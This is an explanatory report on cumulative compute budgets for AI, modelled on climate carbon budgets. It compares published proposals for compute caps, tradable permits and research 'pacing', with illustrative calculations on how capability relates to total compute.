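# Cumulative compute budgets for AI, modelled on carbon budgets

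## What are a carbon budget and a cumulative compute budget?

A cumulative compute budget is a fixed total of computation that a state or firm may use for artificial intelligence (AI), over a long period or for all time. The idea comes from climate policy, where a carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping warming below a stated level. Emitting more slowly makes a carbon budget last longer but does not make it bigger. A compute budget would work the same way. A firm could use its total quickly or slowly, on one huge model or hundreds of small ones, but would have to stop when the total ran out.

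No complete proposal for a cumulative compute budget seems to have been published. Related schemes exist, such as annual permits and caps on research computation, and so do established terms for measuring computation. The definition of a compute budget below is extrapolated from these and from carbon budgets, and the calculations about it are illustrative.

### Compute, FLOP and chip-hours

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that people in the field use "compute" to mean either hardware (chips and the data centres around them) or the amount of computation a task uses. A budget needs the second meaning, so from here on "compute" means the amount of computation used to develop or run AI systems.

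The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition, multiplication or other piece of arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The article compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s to the car's speed. The abbreviations look alike, but a law that limits total FLOP is very different from one that limits FLOP/s.

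Engineers often measure compute in chip-hours instead. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Converting it to FLOP requires the chip's rated speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that speed it reaches on real work. (Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.) For example, a chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 operations in an hour, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A chip twice as fast performs twice as many at the same utilisation. Chip-hours are therefore useful for tracking compute inside one data centre, but a budget meant to last for many years is better stated in FLOP, because the amount of compute in a chip-hour changes as hardware improves.

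An AI developer uses compute for training, research experiments and serving users. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as the most compute-intensive part of development. Research experiments include trial runs, tests of new methods and small models that nobody outside the firm sees. Public figures mostly omit these experiments, because estimates of a model's "training compute" typically cover only the final large run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Engineers call serving users inference. A single chatbot answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular model may answer hundreds of millions of people, and its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according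 to the same article.

Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the easiest of these to control. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making them. Big clusters of chips also draw a lot of power and are hard to hide. The paper lists changing the overall pace of AI progress among the things governments could do with control over compute, though its co-authors disagree widely about which of the listed measures would be desirable.

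### The carbon budget

The carbon budget is based on the finding that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes causes 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. It also estimated that people emitted 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, give or take 240. Together, these estimates imply 1.08°C of warming, almost exactly the 1.07°C of human-caused warming that the panel reports for the 2010s. The match makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the 1.07°C also reflects warming from other gases and cooling from aerosol pollution.

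If warming follows cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, a limit on warming implies a limit on those emissions. The IPCC defines a carbon budget as the maximum cumulative net carbon dioxide emissions that would hold warming to a given level with a given probability, after allowing for the other things that warm or cool the climate. The total carbon budget is counted from before industrialisation, and the remaining carbon budget from a recent date. The definition also implies that net emissions must reach zero for temperature to stabilise at any level.

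The newest estimate of the remaining carbon budget dates from 10 November 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, which announced that year's edition of the Global Carbon Budget, gives 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C. That would last about three and a half years at the 43.3 billion tonnes the project expects people to emit in 2026. Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the same findings, adds that this budget is counted from the start of 2027 and gives only a 50% chance of staying under 1.5°C. The estimates for 1.7°C and 2°C are 510 billion and 1,035 billion tonnes.

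A crude calculation shows where such figures come from. Portfolio reports that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, which leaves 0.13°C before 1.5°C. Dividing this by the slope gives a budget of about 290 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or 210 to 480 billion across the slope's likely range. The published estimates for that date are well below the middle figure. The previous edition from the Global Carbon Project gave 170 billion tonnes, and IGCC, a separate yearly update of climate indicators, gave 130 billion. The full calculation also includes other terms, among them the warming still to come from gases other than carbon dioxide and from feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

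The carbon budget is an estimate that scientists keep revising. The Global Carbon Project's figure for 1.5°C fell by only 20 billion tonnes between the two editions, although people emitted roughly twice that in the year between. (Even that year's emissions are provisional. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), which the project's lead scientist co-wrote, puts the change in fossil emissions anywhere from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%.) The estimate of 130 billion tonnes did not fall after a year in which people emitted about 42 billion. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* explains that a reassessment found less human-caused warming than scientists had expected, which largely cancelled the year's emissions. The choice of odds matters even more than the revisions. The budget for an 83% chance of staying under 1.5°C is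 30 billion tonnes, compared with 130 billion for an even chance.

A carbon budget doesn't determine how much each emitter may emit. Cap-and-trade is a standard tool governments use to hold a group of emitters to a total. The regulator sets a cap on emissions for a period and gives away or auctions allowances that add up to it, each good for one tonne. Firms may trade allowances during the period. At the end, each firm must surrender one allowance for every tonne it emitted, or pay a penalty if it has too few. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes and receive 80 allowances, and that cutting a tonne costs the first factory €10 and the second €50. Without trade, each cuts 20 tonnes, at a combined cost of €1,200. If they can trade, the first factory cuts 40 tonnes for €400 and sells its 20 spare allowances to the second at a price between €10 and €50. Emissions total 160 tonnes either way.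 The European Union has run a scheme of this type for power stations and factories since 2005. Regulators normally set caps for a year or a few years at a time, so to meet a carbon budget, the caps for all the years must add up to no more than the budget.

### Three ways to limit compute

In a cumulative compute budget for AI, a government, or several governments by treaty, would set a total number of FLOP and a date from which to start counting. It would then issue allowances to states or firms, each a right to use a stated amount of that total. Holders would surrender allowances as they ran computations, and under a lifetime budget they would receive no more once those ran out.

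The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Carbon budgets count *net* emissions, so a country can offset some of its emissions by planting a forest, but nobody can undo a computation. The size of a carbon budget also follows from a temperature target and the measured slope of warming against total emissions. Unless AI capability turns out to follow total compute in roughly the same way, a compute budget has no such slope, and somebody simply has to pick the total.

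Governments could also limit compute in two simpler ways. A per-run cap limits the FLOP a developer may use to train any one model. An installed-stock cap limits the number or total speed of AI chips an actor may hold. If using compute is like driving, a per-run cap limits the length of each trip, an installed-stock cap limits the fleet, and a cumulative budget limits the total distance driven.

A limit of any of these kinds differs from the compute thresholds in AI law. President Biden's executive order of 2023 (which President Trump later revoked) and the EU's AI Act both used an amount of training compute to decide which models bring extra duties for their developers, such as reporting and evaluation. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on these duties but may continue training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds this way, to pick out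 models for closer scrutiny.

In the EU's AI Act, the "cumulative" compute used for training means all the computation that went into one model before its release, including steps such as fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. Readers familiar with carbon budgets will naturally take the word to mean a running total for the whole firm, but the Act's measure doesn't add up compute across models. A firm that trains twenty models has twenty separate totals.

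### A firm with 100,000 chips

The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical firm, whose figures describe no real company or proposal. The firm owns 100,000 AI chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and runs them day and night at 40% utilisation.

- Rated speed of all the chips together: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
- Speed on real work: 10²⁰ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
- Compute in a year of about 31.6 million seconds: roughly 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

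Now suppose the firm has a lifetime budget of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and everything its chips do counts against it, whether training, experiments or serving users. The budget would last about four years, because it equals about 3.5 billion chip-hours and the firm uses about 880 million a year.

The table compares this budget with the other two limits. The per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is as arbitrary as the other numbers. A run of that size would occupy all the firm's chips for about 29 days.

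| Limit | What it restricts | Level in the example | What the firm could use in ten years with its present chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap | FLOP used to train any one model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with at most 10²⁶ for training any one model |
| Installed-stock cap | Number or total speed of chips | 100,000 chips | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, split among models as the firm likes |
| Cumulative compute budget | All FLOP the firm ever uses | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, gone after about four years |

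The four-year estimate assumes that the firm keeps the same number of chips and uses them at the same rate. If it used them at half that rate, the budget would last eight years. If it doubled its number of chips at the start of each new year, it would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the first year and 2.5 × 10²⁷ in the second, and would run out around three months into the third. Yearly doubling seems a reasonable assumption for this industry. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, although that figure describes single models, not whole firms.

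Faster chips have a similar effect. Suppose the firm replaces all 100,000 chips with ones that are twice as fast and runs them at the same utilisation. An installed-stock cap that counts chips would let it use twice as much compute every year. If the cap counted total speed, the firm would have to switch off half of the new chips. Under the cumulative budget, it could run them all but would use up a full budget in two years.

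## Who has proposed compute budgets or permits, and how would they work?

No proposal published so far seems to set a lifetime limit on total compute. Several would limit how much compute AI developers may use in a month or a year, and some of these would let developers trade the right to use it. Others would limit individual models or hardware.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) suggest personal and institutional "compute budgets" as one way to limit AI's energy use in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, but they give the idea one sentence and specify neither a time period nor a rule for dividing the budgets. They worry about the rebound effect, in which people respond to cheaper computing by doing more of it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps, tend to do better with more steps, so Wiesner and colleagues see no point at which demand would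 level off. Even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, they expect that developers would use the gains for deeper reasoning and wider use. A fixed cap on compute would still hold however efficient the technology became.

*Using Budgets to Reduce Application Emissions* (2026) describes a scheme closer in form to a cumulative compute budget. It gives a piece of software a total allowance to use over a set lifetime, so the software can exceed its average rate in busy hours as long as it stays within the total. However, the allowance covers carbon emissions rather than compute, and the "lifetime" is only the operator's billing cycle or the emissions pricing cycle, whichever is shorter.

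Treaty proposals mostly limit single models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four give numbers, all of them thresholds for the FLOP used in training, the FLOP used in further training, or the speed of hardware in FLOP/s. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the loosest above 10²⁷. Despite its title, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a cap on each training run, not on the world's total compute.

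Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes metered chips, which could be used to enforce a compute budget. A "governor" could license a certain amount of training or inference, and the chips would switch themselves off once they had used it. Somebody would still have to decide how many FLOP to license and whether to renew the licence.

"Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), also describes tradable production permits. Countries would agree to cap their total production of robots and compute. Companies would buy permits at auction and trade them freely, and the state would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". A cap on production limits how fast the stock of chips can grow, but the chips can run for as long as they last. If a country let the hypothetical firm of the previous section build 20,000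 chips a year, and each chip lasted five years, the firm would end up with a steady 100,000 chips and could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP every year indefinitely.

### Tradable permits for training

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), Joel Christoph proposes a cap-and-trade system for compute to give developers a financial reason to invest in safety. He is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who works on the economics of AI governance, according to his World Economic Forum profile. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are "high-stakes". It would then cap the total compute for all such runs in a given period and auction permits in units of compute, which developers could resell.

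The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would assess its safeguards, and their findings would set a multiplier to apply to its compute. Christoph gives no figures, so suppose two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If permits cost $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the first pays $80 million and the second $150 million. The second developer would save money by matching the first one's safeguards if doing so cost less than $70 million. Bank regulators similarly require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets.

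The multiplier makes it harder to fix the total amount of compute. If the regulator issues permits for 10²⁷ FLOP and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.5, developers can perform 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The regulator could issue fewer permits to compensate, but it would have to predict the multipliers before the auction. Christoph might not mind the extra compute, since he wants to reduce risk and says that "compute is not harm".

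He doesn't specify the size of the cap, the length of the period, or whether developers could save permits. Developers wouldn't need permits to serve users or to run experiments too small to count as high-stakes. He admits that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold. He presents permits as one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses.

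Because Christoph's cap applies per period, it sets no lifetime total. A series of yearly caps could set one if the caps shrank fast enough. For example, if the first cap is 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP and each later one is three-quarters of the one before, the caps never add up to more than 1.25 × 10²⁷ ÷ 0.25 = 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, however long the scheme runs. This was the lifetime budget of the hypothetical firm. With a level cap, the total passes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the fifth year and keeps growing. A regulator could therefore build a cumulative budget from annual permits, but only by committing to the whole series of caps in advance, and no proposal discussed here includes such a commitment.

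### Tradable allowances for serving users

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a scheme to make AI companies more efficient rather than slow them down. They argue that efficiency would reduce emissions and help academics and small companies, who can't afford to compete on scale. A governing body would give each large AI company a free annual allowance for inference. A company could sell whatever it didn't need or save it for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty for going over.

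Training and research would need no allowance, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all development would be unrealistic and damage research. Inference still uses a lot of compute. They estimate that an average query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. This comes to 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which they round to 10²⁷, about the amount they say the largest training runs are approaching.

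The allowances are in units of power, for instance ten allowances of one megawatt each. How many FLOP a company can perform with them depends on how efficient its chips are. If the hypothetical firm's chips draw one kilowatt each, ten megawatts will run 10,000 of them for a year, which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With chips that do twice as much work per watt, the same allowances permit 2.5 × 10²⁶. Measuring allowances in power suits a scheme to limit emissions, but a limit on compute set this way loosens whenever hardware becomes more efficient.

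Companies that perform more FLOP would also receive more free allowances. Bornstein and Bedi would allocate them in proportion to the FLOP each company already performs, multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP. In the basic case, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would receive enough to continue at its present level. They expect the benchmark to tighten every year and total FLOP to fall as a result. But companies whose efficiency improves as fast as the benchmark tightens could perform as many FLOP as before.

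The paper also contains a mathematical argument that trading reduces compute. Let *x* be the number of FLOP a company uses for inference in a year. Bornstein and Bedi assume that its models' error, or loss, is 1/xᵏ, where *k* is some positive number, so that more compute always helps but helps less and less. Each FLOP costs *a* to perform. The company tries to make its utility, *u*, as large as possible:

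u = −1/xᵏ − ax

One more FLOP reduces the loss by k/x^(k+1) and costs *a*. The company keeps adding compute until the two are equal, at

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now give the company allowances for *F* FLOP, which it can buy or sell at a price *b*. If it uses *x*, it can sell the remaining F − x, or must buy the difference if it uses more than *F*. Its utility becomes

u = −1/xᵏ − ax + b(F − x).

Every FLOP now costs *a* to perform and also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for *b*. The full cost of a FLOP is a + b, so the company's best choice is

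x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

This is smaller than before if *b* is above zero. For instance, with k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units of compute without trading and 5 at an allowance price of 0.03.

The algebra is right, but it proves less than it seems to, because the allowance *F* drops out of the answer. A fixed price *b* has exactly the same effect on the company's choice of *x* as a tax of *b* on each FLOP. The allowance still affects whether the company gains. If two companies each use 5 units, one with allowances for 10 sells 5 and ends up better off than without the scheme, while one with allowances for 4 buys 1 and ends up worse off. Bornstein and Bedi do say that a company gains only if its allowance is large enough.

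In a real market, the price would depend on the number of allowances. Suppose all companies are identical and each receives allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.03, they all want to sell 5 and none wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and they all go back to using 10. If each receives allowances for only 4, they all want to buy, and the price rises until each wants to use only 4. The reduction therefore comes from scarce allowances, which the theorem implicitly assumes by assuming a positive price. The model also covers only a single year and leaves out saving, although the scheme allows it. A company that expected allowances to become more expensive might use less this year to use more later.

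A company can use less compute and still have better AI. Bornstein and Bedi say that *k* in their model can be set higher if a given loss takes fewer FLOP to reach, which is the effect of better software. Without the scheme, the company in the example uses 10 units and has a loss of 1/10, or 0.1. If the scheme adds an allowance price of 0.03 and better software raises *k* from 1 to 2, the company cuts its compute by almost two-thirds, to about 3.7 units, and its performance improves, with a loss of 1/3.7², or about 0.07. The scheme also exempts training, so it would not stop the company from building a more capable model.

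### Limits on research compute

Other proposals would limit the compute used to improve AI. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) describes what he calls a FLOP cap, which is very close to a compute budget except that it renews. It would limit the total number of operations a researcher or developer can use in a period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. This is tiny by the industry's standards. One of the hypothetical firm's chips, running continuously, would use it up in 29 days.

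Barnett also suggests renewing the budget only after an audit confirms that the developer did nothing prohibited with the last one. The long-run total would then depend on how often audits took place. Twelve audits a year would allow 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and 24 would allow twice as much. He contrasts FLOP caps with hardware caps, his term for installed-stock caps.

He uses the idea of a budget to ask how many past improvements in AI methods researchers could have made under compute caps of various sizes, and concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow such progress dramatically. He doesn't recommend a particular budget or discuss trading.

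The idea of slowing AI research became much more prominent in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated development, AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems, so each advance might speed up the next. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published a week later, puts the number of signatories at over 1,000, and a later report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy institute, puts it at over 1,300.

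According to IFP, the signatories claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to "pace" it is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first claim, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. It also objects that "pacing" is vague and could mean many different policies. The AI Futures Project and IFP use the word to mean quite different things.

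Before the letter came out, Felipe Calero had already worked out a limit in absolute amounts of compute. Writing as felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, he proposes a hard cap on the compute that each company may devote to research and development in a year. This R&D compute includes failed experiments as well as final training runs. He estimates that final runs account for only about a tenth of the total, so a limit on them alone would leave most of the research untouched. (He warns that the ratio comes from an estimate for one lab in one year, plus some financial disclosures by smaller Chinese companies.)

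Calero would add a progressive tax on R&D compute below the cap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute costs $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP a year. The first 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP are untaxed, the next 3 × 10²⁶ are taxed at 10%, and the rest, up to the cap, are taxed at 50%. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP spends $800 million on compute and pays another $180 million in tax. A startup that stays within the first 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP pays no tax, and no company can exceed the cap by paying more.

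He wants both a cap and a tax because he thinks AI could cause two kinds of harm. Some harms, such as a catastrophe from a system that humans can't control, might arrive suddenly once AI became capable enough, and a cap is safer against these. Others, such as disruption to society, would probably grow gradually, and a tax lets the most valuable research continue while discouraging the rest. The tax would become less effective as companies became willing to pay more for compute. A separate cap on single training runs would prevent a company from using its whole year's R&D compute on one model.

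Calero considers cap-and-trade and finds it less attractive for AI than for carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but a FLOP spent on frontier research isn't equivalent to a FLOP spent at a startup. This seems right and is a serious problem for tradable compute budgets. If a startup sells its allowance to the leading developer, total compute stays the same but the most advanced research may speed up. Calero notes that a market works badly if the buyers willing to pay most also create the most risk. Christoph's multipliers could correct for this, but only if evaluators can measure the risk well.

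Calero's cap would limit how fast a company can use research compute, but not how much it can use in total. The cap could rise over the years, and a company could earn a higher one by making an approved case that it can manage faster progress safely. A lifetime budget with no annual limit would let a company hold back for years while hardware and methods improved, then use most of its budget in a few months. Calero's scheme prevents this. He worries about the same kind of jump when a government lifts a temporary pause.

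Calero acknowledges that a company might split itself into several firms to get several caps, so regulators would have to count related firms together. He also acknowledges that caps on individual companies would hold back only the leaders, and the others would catch up. Companies would still learn from one another's published work, so he thinks a cap on the whole field might also be necessary.

The AI Futures Project proposes regulating how companies divide their compute between different purposes. In its main example, a company must use at least 70% for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. It could still use that share for capabilities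 research, but it would fund the work alone and its competitors would benefit too. The group still assumes in its modelling that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of the company's compute to capabilities research would.

Limiting research to a share of a firm's compute is a weak constraint when the firm's total compute is growing. With 100,000 chips, the hypothetical firm could use 5% of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on capabilities research in a year. After doubling its chips four times, it could use 10²⁷ FLOP, most of what all its chips could do in a year at the start. Calero's cap would stay at the level the regulator set, however many chips the firm bought. The AI Futures Project lists absolute maximums among the possible designs for pacing but doesn't develop one. Instead, it would have the government measure AI capabilities and adjust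 the shares accordingly.

The group has reservations about its own percentages. It expects a constant share to cause most of the delay while AI is still relatively weak, but thinks slowing down matters most later, as AI research becomes highly automated. One alternative would allow companies to use AI in their research only if the AI finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would have outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work and keep it below a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers this second alternative the best option in principle, but thinks a government might carry it out badly. For an immediate pause, a government could set the share for outside customers at 100%.

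IFP proposes a version of pacing that would be used only if needed. Experts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If AI development crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff from that research to serving users, building applications, or making AI and society safer. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to write guidelines for this in advance. It does not ask the government or companies to commit to following them, and does not claim that research is automated enough to justify using them now.

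This definition of pacing doesn't limit a company's total compute. IFP says that a "paced" form of automated research might improve AI much faster than research does today. Because its proposal concerns which kinds of research a company does, it could work alongside a compute budget but can't substitute for one.

The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Unit of the limit | Period | What it covers | Tradable? |
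|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute, weighted by risk | Fixed period, length left open | High-stakes training runs | Yes |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power, converted to FLOP | One year, with saving | Inference by large AI companies | Yes |
| Barnett | FLOP | One month, for example, or until the next audit | All operations by a researcher or developer | No rule given |
| Calero | FLOP | One year, plus a cap on each training run | Each company's R&D compute | No |
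| AI Futures Project | Percentage of a company's compute | Ongoing, with adjustable shares | All compute at frontier AI companies | No rule given |
| IFP | Risk thresholds, with no amount of compute | Once AI development crosses a threshold | Automated research likely to pose severe risks | Not applicable |
| "Plan A", as quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* | Robots and compute built | No period given | Production in the participating countries | Yes |

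## Does capability follow total compute as warming follows total emissions?

A carbon budget makes sense because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming no matter who emits it or when. How much a FLOP adds to AI capability depends heavily on who uses it and when, so a lifetime compute budget has a weaker basis. A FLOP achieves more each year as methods improve, and many small training runs don't add up to a large one. A compute budget could still be useful, but its size would be a policy choice that isn't based on a physical law.

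### Why warming follows total emissions

Warming rises nearly linearly with total emissions because several effects happen to offset each other. Land and oceans absorb about 56% of the carbon dioxide people emit each year, according to Allan, Arias and colleagues in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*. The rest stays in the air and traps heat, but each extra tonne there traps less than the one before, because the heating effect rises with the logarithm of the concentration. By itself, this would make later emissions cause less warming than earlier ones. But as total emissions grow, the oceans become less able to absorb carbon and heat, so more of each tonne stays in the air and more of the trapped heat stays near the surface. The IPCC reports that all the studies it reviewed attribute the near-constant warming per tonne to this offset.

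A rough calculation shows how the offset can work. In 2019 the air contained 410 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and about 44% of each tonne emitted stayed there. At 560 parts per million, an extra unit of carbon dioxide would trap about 27% less heat than in 2019. If 60% of each tonne then stayed in the air, a tonne would trap almost exactly as much heat as before. (The 60% is an invented figure. Because the oceans would also be absorbing less heat, a smaller rise would be enough.)

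The timing of emissions hardly matters, for a related reason. After an emission, the ocean slowly absorbs some of the carbon, which reduces the warming. It also slowly warms up and draws less heat from the air, which increases the warming. Both effects depend on how fast surface water mixes into the deep ocean, so they happen at similar speeds and roughly cancel. The IPCC estimates a delay of about ten years between a large pulse of carbon dioxide and the rise in temperature. *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* (Matthews et al., 2009) reports that the extra warming then stays about the same for decades to centuries.

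Allen, Frame and colleagues (2009), in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, ran simple models of the climate and carbon cycle over a wide range of emission paths. They found peak warming "remarkably insensitive" to the timing of emissions and their peak yearly rate. They concluded that a limit on total emissions would be more robust to scientific uncertainty than a limit on the yearly rate or on the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

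*Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C* (Meinshausen et al., 2009) estimated the odds of exceeding 2°C for different emission totals. Emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ between 2000 and 2050 would give a 25% chance, and 1,440 billion tonnes would give a 50% chance. A government can therefore choose an acceptable risk and look up the corresponding budget. Nobody can yet do this for compute. To say that 10²⁸ FLOP gives a 25% chance of some dangerous capability, a forecaster would also have to know when developers will use those FLOP, in how many runs, and with which methods.

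The climate relation has limits too. The IPCC has high confidence that it holds up to about 5,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than twice what people had emitted by 2019, but only medium confidence up to about 11,000 billion tonnes. The timing of emissions would start to matter at very high or very low emission rates. The slope is also uncertain, since the top of its likely range is 2.3 times the bottom. The World Climate Research Programme's *TCRE and ZEC Assessment Workshop* (2025) describes an effort to reassess it before the next round of IPCC reports. But scientists are trying to measure one fairly stable number, while the corresponding number for compute changes every year.

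### A later FLOP does more

"Effective compute" takes better methods into account. Let *C* be an amount of compute in FLOP, and let a(t) be algorithmic efficiency at time *t*, or how much capability a FLOP buys relative to a FLOP at the start. Effective compute is then

E = a(t) × C.

At the start, a = 1. If efficiency triples every year, a(t) = 3ᵗ, and after four years a = 3⁴ = 81. One FLOP used then achieves as much as 81 used at the start. The tripling is an assumption for illustration, but a plausible one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a would be about 40 after four years.

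Now take the hypothetical firm with a lifetime budget of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it could use the whole budget at the start, it would get 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. If it used the budget evenly over four years, at 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, it would get

E = 1.25 × 10²⁷ × (3⁴ − 1) / ln 3 ≈ 9.1 × 10²⁸,

which is 18 times as much. If it waited four years and then used everything at once, it would get about 4 × 10²⁹, or 81 times as much. The regulator's accounts would show the same 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in every case.

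The firm couldn't use its whole budget at once, because its 100,000 chips would take about four years to get through it. Finishing in six months would require about eight times as many chips. Unlike a cumulative budget alone, a cap on the installed stock of chips would hinder this plan. An allowance that lost two-thirds of its value each year would also remove the reward for waiting in this example.

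Efficiency improves through research, which uses compute, but the formula treats it as depending only on time. That may be a fair approximation for a single firm that waits, because it can benefit from everyone else's research. If every developer in the world saved its budget for later, efficiency would rise much more slowly and waiting would gain them less. A single value of *a* also leaves out a lot of variation. A new method might help more with large runs than small ones, or improve a model's coding but not its knowledge of biology.

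Still, even at the slower rate, the capability gained per FLOP would change by a factor of 2.5 in a single year. That is more than the likely range for warming per tonne of emissions, which spans a factor of 2.3 after decades of research.

### Ten small runs don't make a large one

Ten power stations that each emit a million tonnes of carbon dioxide cause as much warming as one that emits ten million. Ten training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10²⁷, but they produce ten separate models that have learned many of the same things. Normally, none of the ten is as capable as the single large model.

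Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, or error, falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase the compute, data and number of parameters used to train it. As a simplification, suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of the effective compute in a model's training run, so that every tenfold increase adds one point. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then scores 26, and a run of 10²⁷ scores 27. The hypothetical firm's best model would score 27.7 if the firm put its whole budget into one run at the start, but only 26 if it split the budget into fifty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

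Together with the timing effect, this means a firm can get a better model by using one-fiftieth of its budget later than by using the whole budget at the start. Suppose the firm waits four years while efficiency triples annually, then trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The run's effective compute is 8.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for a score of 27.9.

The heating effect of carbon dioxide is also logarithmic, but warming rises in a roughly straight line with total emissions because the oceans' uptake weakens. Something similar would happen with compute if algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially with the total compute that developers had used so far. For runs of a given size, each further FLOP of the world's total would then add the same amount to the logarithm of effective compute, and a compute budget would have a constant slope, as a carbon budget does. Research compute probably raises efficiency, but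 no published measurement seems to show that the relation is exponential.

The logarithm also predicts loss much better than it predicts capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that real-world abilities improve less regularly with compute, sometimes in sudden jumps. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten runs a tenth of that size would have used the same total compute, but would probably have produced only models that couldn't do arithmetic.

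Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of the tests. If a test gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. The article argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. Who is right affects how well a regulator could predict which training run will be dangerous, but it makes little difference to whether capability follows total compute. Even if improvement is steady, each model's performance depends on its own training, so a firm's total compute is a poor guide to it.

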